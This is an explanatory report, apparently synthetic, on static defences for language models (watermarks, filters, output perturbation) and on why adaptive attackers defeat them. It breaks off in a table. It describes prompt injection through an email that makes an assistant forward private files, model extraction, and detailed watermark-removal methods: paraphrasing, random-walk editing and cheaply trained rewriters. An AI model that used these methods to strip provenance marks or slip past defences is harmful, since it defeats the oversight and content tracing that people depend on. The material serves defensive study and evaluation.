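# Static watermarks, rule-based filters and output perturbation as defences for language models, and why adaptive attackers evade them

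## What fixed defences protect and what an adaptive attacker is

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, such as a question or the opening of a document, and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Google spend heavily on training these models and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Other developers publish the trained parameters, called the weights, for anyone to download under a licence. A customer can copy the model, a licensee can retrain it for a forbidden purpose, and a user can prompt it to break its own rules. Developers try to prevent this with defences that they set up once and don't change: hidden statistical marks in text or weights, rules and filters on inputs and outputs, and deliberate distortion or withholding of outputs. Such a defence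 may work well against people who have never heard of it but poorly against someone who has studied it.

### How a language model produces text

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put the typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. At every step the model takes all the tokens so far and gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

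pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

Here lₖ is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, but adding 5 to just one would make that token much more likely.

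The software then picks a token, either by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding). It appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

How much real choice there is at a given step varies enormously, and entropy measures it:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the three-token example has an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 if all three tokens were equally likely. Raising the first logit from 2 to 10 reduces the entropy to about 0.002, so the model outputs that token practically every time.

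Steps of the second sort are common. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems and computed the entropy of its next-token predictions for more than a million tokens of its reasoning. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. Only a fifth were above 0.672, which is slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss if the logarithm is natural, as is usual. The near-certain tokens were mostly word endings, bits of code and parts of mathematical expressions, while the high-entropy tokens were words like "however" and "suppose". These results cover one model on one kind of text, and a short story would presumably have a larger share of high-entropy tokens.

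A mark can be hidden in text only where there is a choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". A person and a machine would both write "Obama" there, so the word doesn't show who wrote it, and forcing a different one would spoil the sentence.

### The three threats

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) formalises this as an attacker sending prompts x₁ to x_N to a target model M, collecting the answers M(x₁) to M(x_N), and training a second model to reproduce them as closely as possible. When engineers do this with permission, they call it distillation, with the target as the teacher and the copy as the student. The survey also mentions continuing and contested allegations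 that some developers built commercial models through model extraction.

An attacker can also try to steal a model's parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the ordinary API for less than 20 dollars. They had OpenAI's approval and deleted the data afterwards. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the layer's width and estimated that recovering the layer itself would cost under 2,000 dollars in queries. The final layer is a small part of a model and not enough to run a rival service, but OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response.

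Unauthorised fine-tuning is further training of a model against its licence or the provider's rules. For example, a firm might download weights whose licence forbids commercial use, train them for a few days on its own customer-service records, and sell the result under a new name. The original developer then has to show that the product came from its model, even though the two give different answers. Unauthorised fine-tuning can also happen when the provider keeps the weights and offers training as a service, if a customer uploads examples that teach the model to misbehave. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) calls this harmful fine-tuning and classes it with data poisoning, since in both the attacker works through the training data.

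Prompt-level attacks change only the model's input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something that the model's designer has ruled out, usually harmful content. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. For example, a stranger sends the user an email containing text addressed to the user's AI assistant, and the assistant reads it and forwards private files that the user never meant to share.

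### Three families of defence

A watermark is a statistical signal in generated text, determined by a secret number called the watermark key. A fingerprint is a distinctive behaviour or pattern that lets an owner recognise their model or one derived from it. Both are meant to provide evidence after an attack, not to prevent it. Rules and filters inspect prompts, answers, training data or patterns of use, and block or flag what matches. Output perturbation changes, rounds or withholds what the model returns, so that an attacker learns less from each answer.

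| Defence family | Model extraction | Unauthorised fine-tuning | Prompt-level attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Proves copying afterwards, if the student inherits the mark | Proves descent afterwards, if the mark outlives the new training | Not used |
| Rules and filters | Detects suspicious patterns of queries | Prevents, by rejecting training data on the provider's own service; no reach over downloaded weights | Prevents, by blocking the request or the answer |
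| Output perturbation | Prevents in part, by making answers worse material for copying | Not used | Little used; hiding token probabilities removes a score the attacker could optimise |

An owner who relies on proving copying after the fact must find the copy, get enough access to test it, and persuade a court or a platform to act. Prevention has a drawback too, because filters and distortions also affect honest customers.

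In their survey, Zhao and colleagues grade defences against extraction on a scale from "minimal" to "high". They grade output controls "high" against copying of behaviour but "low" against recovery of parameters. These grades are hard to use because they rest on one or two papers for each kind of defence and do not separate attackers who know about the defence from those who don't. Zhao and colleagues also concede that most of these defences have no formal guarantee.

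### Fixed defences, adaptive attackers and what they can reach

A fixed, or static, defence uses a rule, key or distortion that does not change in response to attackers. A defence can use randomness and still be fixed. If a provider adds fresh noise to every answer but always draws it from the same distribution, an attacker who asks often enough can average the noise away.

An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and designs or tunes the attack against it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) emphasise that the defender specifies the defence completely before the attacker builds the attack. The attacker can then use everything known about the defence and is bound only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what an attacker can see and do. They also point out that an attacker has to find only one way through,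 while a defender has to show that there is none.

What the attacker can do depends on access, and five levels matter for language models.

- Text only: the attacker holds some output, such as a marked essay, and can rewrite it but cannot question the model.
- Repeated queries: the attacker chooses prompts and reads the answers, in any number the provider tolerates. This is enough for distillation, for trial and error against a filter, and for spotting regularities across many outputs.
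- Token probabilities: the API also returns the model's probabilities for some or all candidate tokens. The 20-dollar attack on ada and babbage needed this, together with an option that let customers push chosen logits up or down.
- A detector to test against: the attacker can submit text and learn whether it counts as marked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that a watermark's owner may publish the detector or keep it behind an API; even the private version can give an attacker feedback if it answers strangers.
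- The weights: the attacker can compute anything that the model computes, retrain it, and drop any watermark or filter that runs as separate code around the model.

These levels are not strictly ordered. A student may have the university's detector but no access to token probabilities, while a rival laboratory may have access to token probabilities but not the detector.

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker may know how a system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer writing about military ciphers in 1883, required that a system cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that security should depend on a secret key and not on a secret method. Methods leak through staff, captured equipment or patient study of outputs, and replacing a leaked method takes far more work than changing a leaked key.

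Watermarks fit the principle reasonably well because they have a key, but many other fixed defences have no equivalent. With a list of forbidden phrases or a policy of rounding probabilities to two decimal places, the only secret is the method itself, so once an attacker works it out, the defender has no secret left to change.

Secrecy still offers some protection. Athalye and colleagues note that one image defence they broke might be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works. The attacker's expense also matters, though the standard in the security literature is stricter than a business needs. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power and hold that a defence is not truly secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of processors. That standard suits prompt-level attacks, where one success may do the harm, better than it suits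 extraction. A defence against extraction succeeds if it makes copying a model more expensive than training one, even if an attacker with enough money could still get past it.

### Measuring detection and attack

A detector's true positive rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Judging a detector takes both rates, since one that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and a stricter threshold lowers both rates. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose a threshold that, by the mathematics of their test, should flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. In their experiment, the detector flagged 98.4% of roughly 500 marked passages of 200 tokens each.

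Even a small false positive rate matters because innocent cases usually far outnumber guilty ones. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests to a chatbot are attacks, and a filter catches 98% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of the other requests. It flags 980 attacks and 9,990 innocent requests, so about nine in ten of the requests it flags are innocent.

An attacker's performance is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. A low rate can make a defence look stronger than it is if readers forget that attackers can try again. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each input.

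### What image classifiers taught

Researchers learned most of this on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier give the wrong name. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can find one by computing the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, and then changing the pixels in that direction in many small steps.

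Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that they would withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which left the attacker without a usable gradient but did not eliminate the misleading pictures. The researchers broke six of these defences completely and the seventh in part. One defence turned each pixel value into a staircase of zeros and ones, through which no gradient passes, and its designers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy. The researchers computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the staircase, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers had called a stronger attack "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient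 over the random changes reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

The claims of the other two defences held up. Both used adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on attacked pictures until it labels them correctly. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack, at different limits on how far the attacker could alter a picture. Those figures are modest, but these classifiers were just as fixed as the ones that failed. The others failed because they depended on the attacker using one particular method, not because they were fixed.

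*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences that their designers tested against adaptive attacks rose from nearly none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although the designers had tested almost all of them this way. Often the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In one case the designers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues expected the defence to hold. It paired a classifier with a detector for each kind of object, but the designers' attack tried to fool all the detectors when only one of them mattered. Correcting this reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

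Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, but that is not a failure rate for defences in general. They chose the cases to illustrate different ideas, and they counted a defence as circumvented if its accuracy fell well below the published claim, even if it stayed above zero. They also say the underlying techniques may have merit. Their stronger point is that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. A defence can therefore score well against an attacker who ignores it, or who adapted to something else, and still offer almost no protection.

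The same pattern has appeared with language models. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Defences are harder to test on language models than on image classifiers because gradient methods, which worked against image classifiers, are still unreliable on text, and people working by trial and error routinely outperform automated attacks. A prompt filter can therefore look strong simply because the automated attack used to test it was weak.

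## How a statistical watermark is written into text and read back

A text watermark slightly changes how a language model picks each token. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where a provider can make this change. The provider can change the logits, change the probabilities that the softmax computes from them, or leave both alone and change how the software draws a token. In each case a secret key determines the change. Anyone with the key can compute a score for how well a text's tokens match the key, and treat a high enough score as evidence that the model produced the text.

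### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer and colleagues change the logits. For each new token, the software goes through four steps:

1. It feeds the key and the last few tokens into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Most of their experiments used only the one preceding token.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
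3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax and samples a token in the usual way.

In the earlier example of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, suppose that only the second token is green and δ is 2. The logits become 2, 3 and 0, and the second token's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.71. If the first logit were 10 instead of 2, the same bonus would raise the second token's probability only from about 0.0001 to 0.0009, and the model would still choose the first token almost every time. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where several tokens are plausible.

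Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens. A run of 16 green tokens is enough to detect it, but the ban would stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever the hash put "Obama" on the red list.

### Reading the mark back

The detector needs the key and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at every position and counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use about γT green tokens, give or take some random variation. The detector expresses any surplus in standard deviations:

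z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. If the detector counts 140, the z-score is 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. Roughly 8 in a billion unmarked passages would have a surplus that large by chance.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues usually set the threshold at z = 4. With γ at 0.5, a 200-token passage reaches it at 129 green tokens. When they watermarked text from OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, using that γ and a δ of 2, the passages averaged 159.5 green tokens.

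The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A false positive may lead a university to accuse a student of cheating on an essay the student wrote alone. At a threshold of 4, a detector that checks a million honest essays would wrongly flag about 32 of them; at 5, it would most likely flag none. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 reduces the share of marked passages that the detector catches only from 98.4% to 97.8% when δ is 2, but from 76.7% to 50.4% when δ is 1. A provider that wants both a faint mark and very few false accusations will therefore miss much of its own text.

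These false positive rates hold only if every token is an independent draw, and repeated phrases are not independent. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", each repetition of the name adds another green token. Twenty repetitions in 200 tokens would raise the expected z of a human-written article from 0 to 1.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

### Keeping the model's probabilities

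In the green-list scheme, a larger δ makes the mark easier to detect but the writing worse, because the model more often chooses a green word over a better red one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces a different family of watermarks to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These watermarks leave the model's probabilities alone and replace only the source of randomness. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi could recognise the digits in the list of moves afterwards.

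Aaronson's rule goes by the name of Gumbel sampling. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token i in the vocabulary. It then outputs the token with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The formula yields about 0.36, 0.64 and nearly 0, so the software outputs the second token. With other preceding words the numbers would differ, and the first token would usually win.

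Over all possible values of r, each token is chosen with probability exactly pᵢ. This is because −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate pᵢ. The token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) has the shortest wait, and among several such events, each happens first with probability proportional to its rate.

The detector reads the mark by recomputing r for each token in the text. These values average 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because the generator was more likely to choose a token with a high r. In marked text, the average for a token with probability p is 1/(1+p). This is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, 0.67 for one with probability 0.5, and 0.5 for one that was certain, which therefore carries no evidence of the mark.

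### Tournament sampling

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's version, SynthID-Text, which picks each token through a knockout tournament. The software hashes the key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a separate score of 0 or 1 for each round. For a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and the software breaks ties at random. The last token left becomes the next token in the text.

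To see why this leaves the average unchanged, suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.8 and "grey" 0.2, and the software draws two candidates for a single round.

| Scores from the key | How often this happens | Chance that "overcast" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both words score the same | 1/2 | 0.80 |
| Only "overcast" scores 1 | 1/4 | 0.96 (loses only if both candidates are "grey") |
| Only "grey" scores 1 | 1/4 | 0.64 (wins only if both candidates are "overcast") |

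The weighted average is 0.8, as it should be. With three candidates in a match instead of two, the last two chances would be 0.992 and 0.512, and the average would drop to 0.776. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for providers who want a stronger mark and will accept some loss of quality.

The detector averages the scores of all the tokens over all the rounds. The average should be 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, so a passage of 200 tokens yields 6,000 scores, and an average of 0.526 would be four standard deviations above chance. Adding rounds eventually stops helping, because each round leaves less randomness in the model's choice for the next one to use.

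In tests on open models, SynthID-Text's watermark was detected more often than Gumbel sampling's in text of the same length, and its advantage was greatest where the model had little choice of words. The tests used a false positive rate of 1%, which is reasonable for comparing two methods but far too high to accuse anyone on the strength of a detection.

### What "distortion-free" guarantees

Researchers call Gumbel sampling and the two-candidate tournament distortion-free, or non-distortionary. Dathathri and colleagues note that the literature uses these words for several guarantees. The weakest covers one token at a time. Averaged over the random seeds, each token is chosen with the probability the model gave it. Stronger versions cover a whole answer or a series of answers.

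All of these are averages over random seeds, but a provider usually keeps using one key. With Gumbel sampling, the key, the prompt and the model's probabilities determine the whole answer. A firm that sent the same request for an advertising slogan twenty times would get the same slogan each time, unless the provider added another source of randomness. Tournament sampling keeps some variety because it draws its candidates at random. Dathathri and colleagues found that it still reduces the differences between answers to the same prompt, but by less than Gumbel sampling does at the same detectability.

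Repetition within one answer causes a similar problem. If the same four tokens appear twice, they produce the same seed, and the text can fall into a loop. SynthID-Text therefore switches the watermark off wherever a four-token context has already occurred in the answer. A provider could track these contexts across many answers to recover more of the lost variety, but this would make the watermark harder to detect and require more computation. Google's standard configuration gives its guarantee for one answer at a time.

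Readers do not seem to notice the watermark. Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, about 20 million answers in all. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both well within the range expected by chance. Few users rate answers, so the effective sample was smaller than 20 million, and these ratings are a crude measure of quality. But raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

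Paraphrasing weakens even a distortion-free watermark, and an attacker who collects enough outputs may learn the pattern that the key produces.

### Code, facts and other text with little choice

All of these schemes carry less signal where the model has less choice. By a rough calculation for the green-list scheme, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, the model picks a green word 88% of the time when many words are about equally good, but only half of the time when one word is nearly certain, the same rate as in unmarked text. If a share f of the T tokens are free choices and the rest are nearly certain, the expected z is about 0.76 × f × √T.

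Text made up entirely of free choices would then reach a z of 4 after about 28 tokens. With half the tokens free it would take 110, and with a tenth free about 2,800. Halving the share of free choices quadruples the length the detector needs. In the mathematical reasoning that Wang and colleagues measured, only about a fifth of the tokens had much entropy, so the detector would need about 700 tokens. These figures are only a guide, because real text doesn't divide neatly into free and forced words.

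The failures that Kirchenbauer and colleagues report fit this pattern. When they excluded the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, their detector caught all the rest. The passages it missed included an ice-hockey report full of dates and scores, with a z of 2.4, and a local sports story in which the model had reproduced a human-written article almost word for word. The sports story had a z of −1.1, which means it had slightly fewer green tokens than ordinary text.

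Anthropic points out that code often has to be exact to run. Comments in the code can carry part of the watermark because they can be worded freely, but the working lines carry much less. A short factual answer also carries little of the watermark, because it has few tokens and little choice in what each one can be.

Progress in AI may make this worse. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. Users can also reduce entropy by lowering the "temperature", a setting in many APIs that controls how random the model's choice is. The lowest setting amounts to greedy decoding, which leaves no room for a watermark.

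The watermark also depends on who chose the words, not on who had the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude, Anthropic's model, to clean up or translate their own drafts could add an AI signature to them. This is true of translation, because Claude chooses every word, but Anthropic expects light proofreading to change too little for the detector to register. A positive result therefore cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or only reworked it heavily.

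### How much context to hash

A watermark's designer also chooses how many preceding tokens, h, go into the hash. With h = 1, the green list depends only on the previous token, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 lists. An attacker can start to reconstruct them by counting which tokens follow which in marked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that tabulating every list by brute force takes as many tokens as the vocabulary size raised to the power h + 1, which is 2.5 billion for h = 1 and 125 trillion for h = 2. A longer context also recurs less often, which reduces false positives from repeated phrases and the risk of loops.

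A larger h makes the mark more fragile. If someone changes one word, the detector gets a random result for that word and computes the wrong list for each of the next h tokens. If an editor replaces one token in ten at random, 81% of the tokens and their contexts remain intact with h = 1. Only 59% do with h = 4, the context length in Google's experiments. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend an h of 2 or 3 for the simple scheme.

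A more elaborate proposed rule looks back over a longer stretch of h tokens but uses only one of them, selected by the key, together with the candidate token itself. Changing an earlier token then disturbs a later one only with probability 1/h. This rule is harder for an attacker to work out than a two-token hash because the choice of token varies with the surrounding text.

### Which parts have to stay fixed

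A detector can read a mark only by repeating the computation that produced it. It needs the same key, hash function, context length, tokenizer and green fraction γ, or the same rule for assigning scores in a tournament. If any of these differ, the detector computes different lists or scores, and marked text looks like any other text. The detector's formula does not contain the bias δ, so a provider could vary δ from one answer to the next. This would change how strong the mark is but not which tokens count as green.

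A provider can change the key, but text that people have already copied into emails and essays keeps its old mark. To detect that text, the provider has to keep every old key and test each text against all of them, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. If the key changed every month, testing against a year of keys would raise the false positive rate at a threshold of 4 from about 3 in 100,000 to about 4 in 10,000. Raising the threshold to roughly 4.6 would bring the rate back down, but the test would then miss some weakly marked text.

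Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a related measure: the provider holds several keys and picks one at random for each answer. If the provider balances the lists so that every word is green under half of the keys, counting words across many answers no longer reveals a bias. However, the set of keys stays fixed, and the detector has to try each one.

### Where providers use text watermarks

By October 2024 Google was marking answers in its Gemini chatbots with SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues believe was the first large-scale deployment of its kind. The watermark has a negligible effect on speed. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, watermarking with a 30-round tournament increased the time per token from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds.

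Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would mark Claude's text with a version of the same method. It says its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that carry the mark, including several released before the announcement. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or two similar settings. The mark contains no information about the user, and Anthropic's key cannot be used to identify text from another company's model.

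Anthropic offers its detector only in a private preview, to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and some businesses that must check their own outputs. The public cannot yet use it to check a suspicious text. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are hard to enforce on open models, which anyone can run without the watermarking code.

### What European law requires

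Much of this recent activity responds to Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, confirms that this period is now over. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU if people inside it use the output, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026), and violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere because it has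 no durable way to limit the mark to one region.

According to the European Commission, the Act says a provider's methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable as far as technically feasible". They should also take account of the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the state of the art. Article 50 does not specify how much editing a mark must survive. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* explains that it also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

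The Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 that fills in some of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations, including Anthropic and Google, had signed by the end of July. The Commission and the AI Board, an advisory committee under the Act, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Providers who don't sign have to show authorities by other means that their methods are good enough.

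According to a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code generally requires two layers of marking, a hidden watermark and digitally signed metadata, on the view that no single technique can meet all four of the Act's requirements. For plain text, which cannot carry metadata, a watermark alone is enough. The code also relaxes its reliability standard for texts under 200 tokens, which is consistent with the z-test being less reliable when there are fewer tokens to count.

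According to the same summary, marks must withstand both ordinary processing and deliberate attempts to alter them. Providers must test their systems before release and regularly afterwards, and their terms of use must forbid customers to remove the marks. They must also supply a detector, usually free of charge, although they may restrict the less reliable results for very short texts to verified experts. Each company's detector still depends on its own secret key, but by 2 February 2027 providers need a way to make their watermarks interoperable.

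## Removing a watermark by rewriting the text

The European code of practice expects marks to withstand deliberate attempts to alter them, and the simplest attempt is to reword the text. The watermark is in the choice of words, but readers mostly care about the meaning, so an attacker can replace the words that carry the mark and keep the content. The attacker doesn't need a key, a detector or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

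### How much of the signal survives

The 200-token passage described earlier has 140 green tokens and a z-score of about 5.7. If a rewriter replaces half the tokens without knowing the lists, about 70 of the 100 remaining tokens are green, and about 50 of the 100 new ones are green by chance. The total falls to about 120 and z to about 2.8. A threshold of 4 would miss most passages like this, while a threshold of 2.33, which gives a false positive rate of 1%, would still catch about 70% of them. Z rises again in longer texts. At 800 tokens, the same 60% share of green gives 80 more green tokens than expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 14.1, so z is about 5.7.

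This calculation favours the defender because it ignores that, when green lists depend on context, changing a token can also alter the lists for the tokens that follow. If each list depends on the preceding token and the rewriter redraws half the tokens at random, only a quarter of the evidence remains, the expected number of green tokens is 110, and z is 1.4. The detector would then need about 1,600 tokens to reach a z of 4, compared with 400 if neighbouring tokens were unaffected.

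Superficial edits often leave the watermark in place. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested attacks on 100 passages marked with Unigram, a version of the green-list scheme that uses the same list for every token. The average z-score was 8.4 before any attack. It was 7.3 after swapping words around, 6.1 after deleting up to a tenth of the words, and between 6.0 and 6.5 after translating the text into French, German or Spanish and back. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it to 5.5 but raised the number of grammatical errors per passage from about 3 to 31.

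Pegasus, a neural network trained to paraphrase, did far better, reducing the average z to 0.9. No passage scored above 3.5, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed them all. Ng and colleagues still give Pegasus a success rate of 23%, because they count an attack as successful only if z falls below 0. Many of their unmarked passages would not meet that standard either. The paraphrases were almost free of grammatical errors, but their measured similarity in meaning to the originals fell by 13%, compared with 4% to 5% for translation.

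### The impossibility argument

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without significantly reducing the quality of the output. They prove that no strong watermark exists if two assumptions hold. The attacker does not have to preserve the meaning of the text. For example, a student who wants to remove the watermark from an essay can turn it into any other essay that would get the same grade.

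One assumption is that the attacker has a judge, meaning a program or person that can tell whether a new answer to the prompt is at least as good as the original. The other is that the attacker has an editor that makes small random changes to an answer and preserves its quality a reasonable share of the time. Repeated edits must also be able to turn any good answer into any other while keeping every answer along the way good.

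The attack is a random walk. The editor proposes a change, and the attacker keeps it if the judge rates the result at least as highly as the original answer. Otherwise, the attacker discards the change and asks for another. The proof that this removes the mark has three steps:

1. After enough accepted changes, the text hardly depends on the starting point, much as a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer depends on its original order. Mathematicians call the number of steps this takes the mixing time.
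2. The editor and the judge know nothing about the watermark key, so the final text is practically independent of the key.
3. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% flags at most 1% of texts that are independent of its key. The attacker therefore succeeds about 99% of the time.

A watermark is credible only if its false positive rate is low, but a low rate also means that nearly all good answers are unmarked. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees about half the success rate given here, because it covers only original answers of at least median quality. A longer version guarantees nearly the full rate.

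Zhang and colleagues defend the use of a judge by arguing that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, and that the attacker could ask the watermarked model itself to grade the text. In their experiments, the main judge was an open-source model trained to predict which answers people prefer. It sometimes missed punctuation mistakes and incoherent phrases, so they added OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as a second check. A reader would notice those errors, but a small edit could also make legal advice wrong in a way the judge could miss, and someone who could not have written the advice themselves would find that harder to spot.

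The editor fails if the prompt has only one right answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format. No watermark can work there either, and Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that watermarks need the same freedom of choice as the attack. That argument seems incomplete, because both need many good answers but the attack also needs small edits that connect them. A rhyming poem or a computer program may have many good versions, but getting from one to another may require changing several lines at once, and the judge would reject each change on its own. The theorem also gives the number of edits only as a multiple of the mixing time, without establishing how long that is for real text.

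Even so, the attack worked on ordinary news text. Zhang and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 7B continue news articles for 200 tokens under three watermarks, then used T5, a weaker model, to replace short spans. The average z fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a distortion-free scheme. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the edited texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals. These averages include only texts on which the attack succeeded.

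When T5 continued the articles on its own, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version in all 40 cases. The attacker therefore obtained better text than T5 could write alone, with the watermark mostly removed.

### Rewriters trained against a watermark

The random walk doesn't use knowledge of how the watermark works. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024) studied an attacker who knows the algorithm but not the key, as designers should expect under Kerckhoffs's principle. This attacker doesn't query the provider's detector or collect watermarked text for training.

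An attacker can use the published algorithm to watermark text from a small open model with their own keys. Because they know the keys, they can check which paraphrases of this text lose the mark. They then train a paraphrasing model to prefer versions that lost the mark and stayed faithful to the text over versions that failed on either count. The keys keep changing, so the model has to learn ways of rewriting that weaken the mark under most keys. Diaa and colleagues suggest that these include avoiding repeated phrases and finding unusual replacements that reduce quality only slightly.

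Generating 7,000 training examples took less than five hours on one data-centre GPU, training took about two more hours, and the total cost was under $10.

Diaa and colleagues tested the trained paraphrasers on four watermarks, including the green-list scheme and Aaronson's, at a false positive rate of 1%. In the main comparison, the provider used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the attacker used the 7-billion-parameter version. At least 96.6% of texts evaded the detector when the paraphraser had trained on the watermark it was attacking, and at least 94.3% did when it had trained on a different one.

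Their tests on Aaronson's watermark, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the provider, help to separate what each part of the attack contributes:

| Attack on Aaronson's watermark | Texts that evaded detection |
|---|---|
| Swapping words, synonyms or contractions | under 20% |
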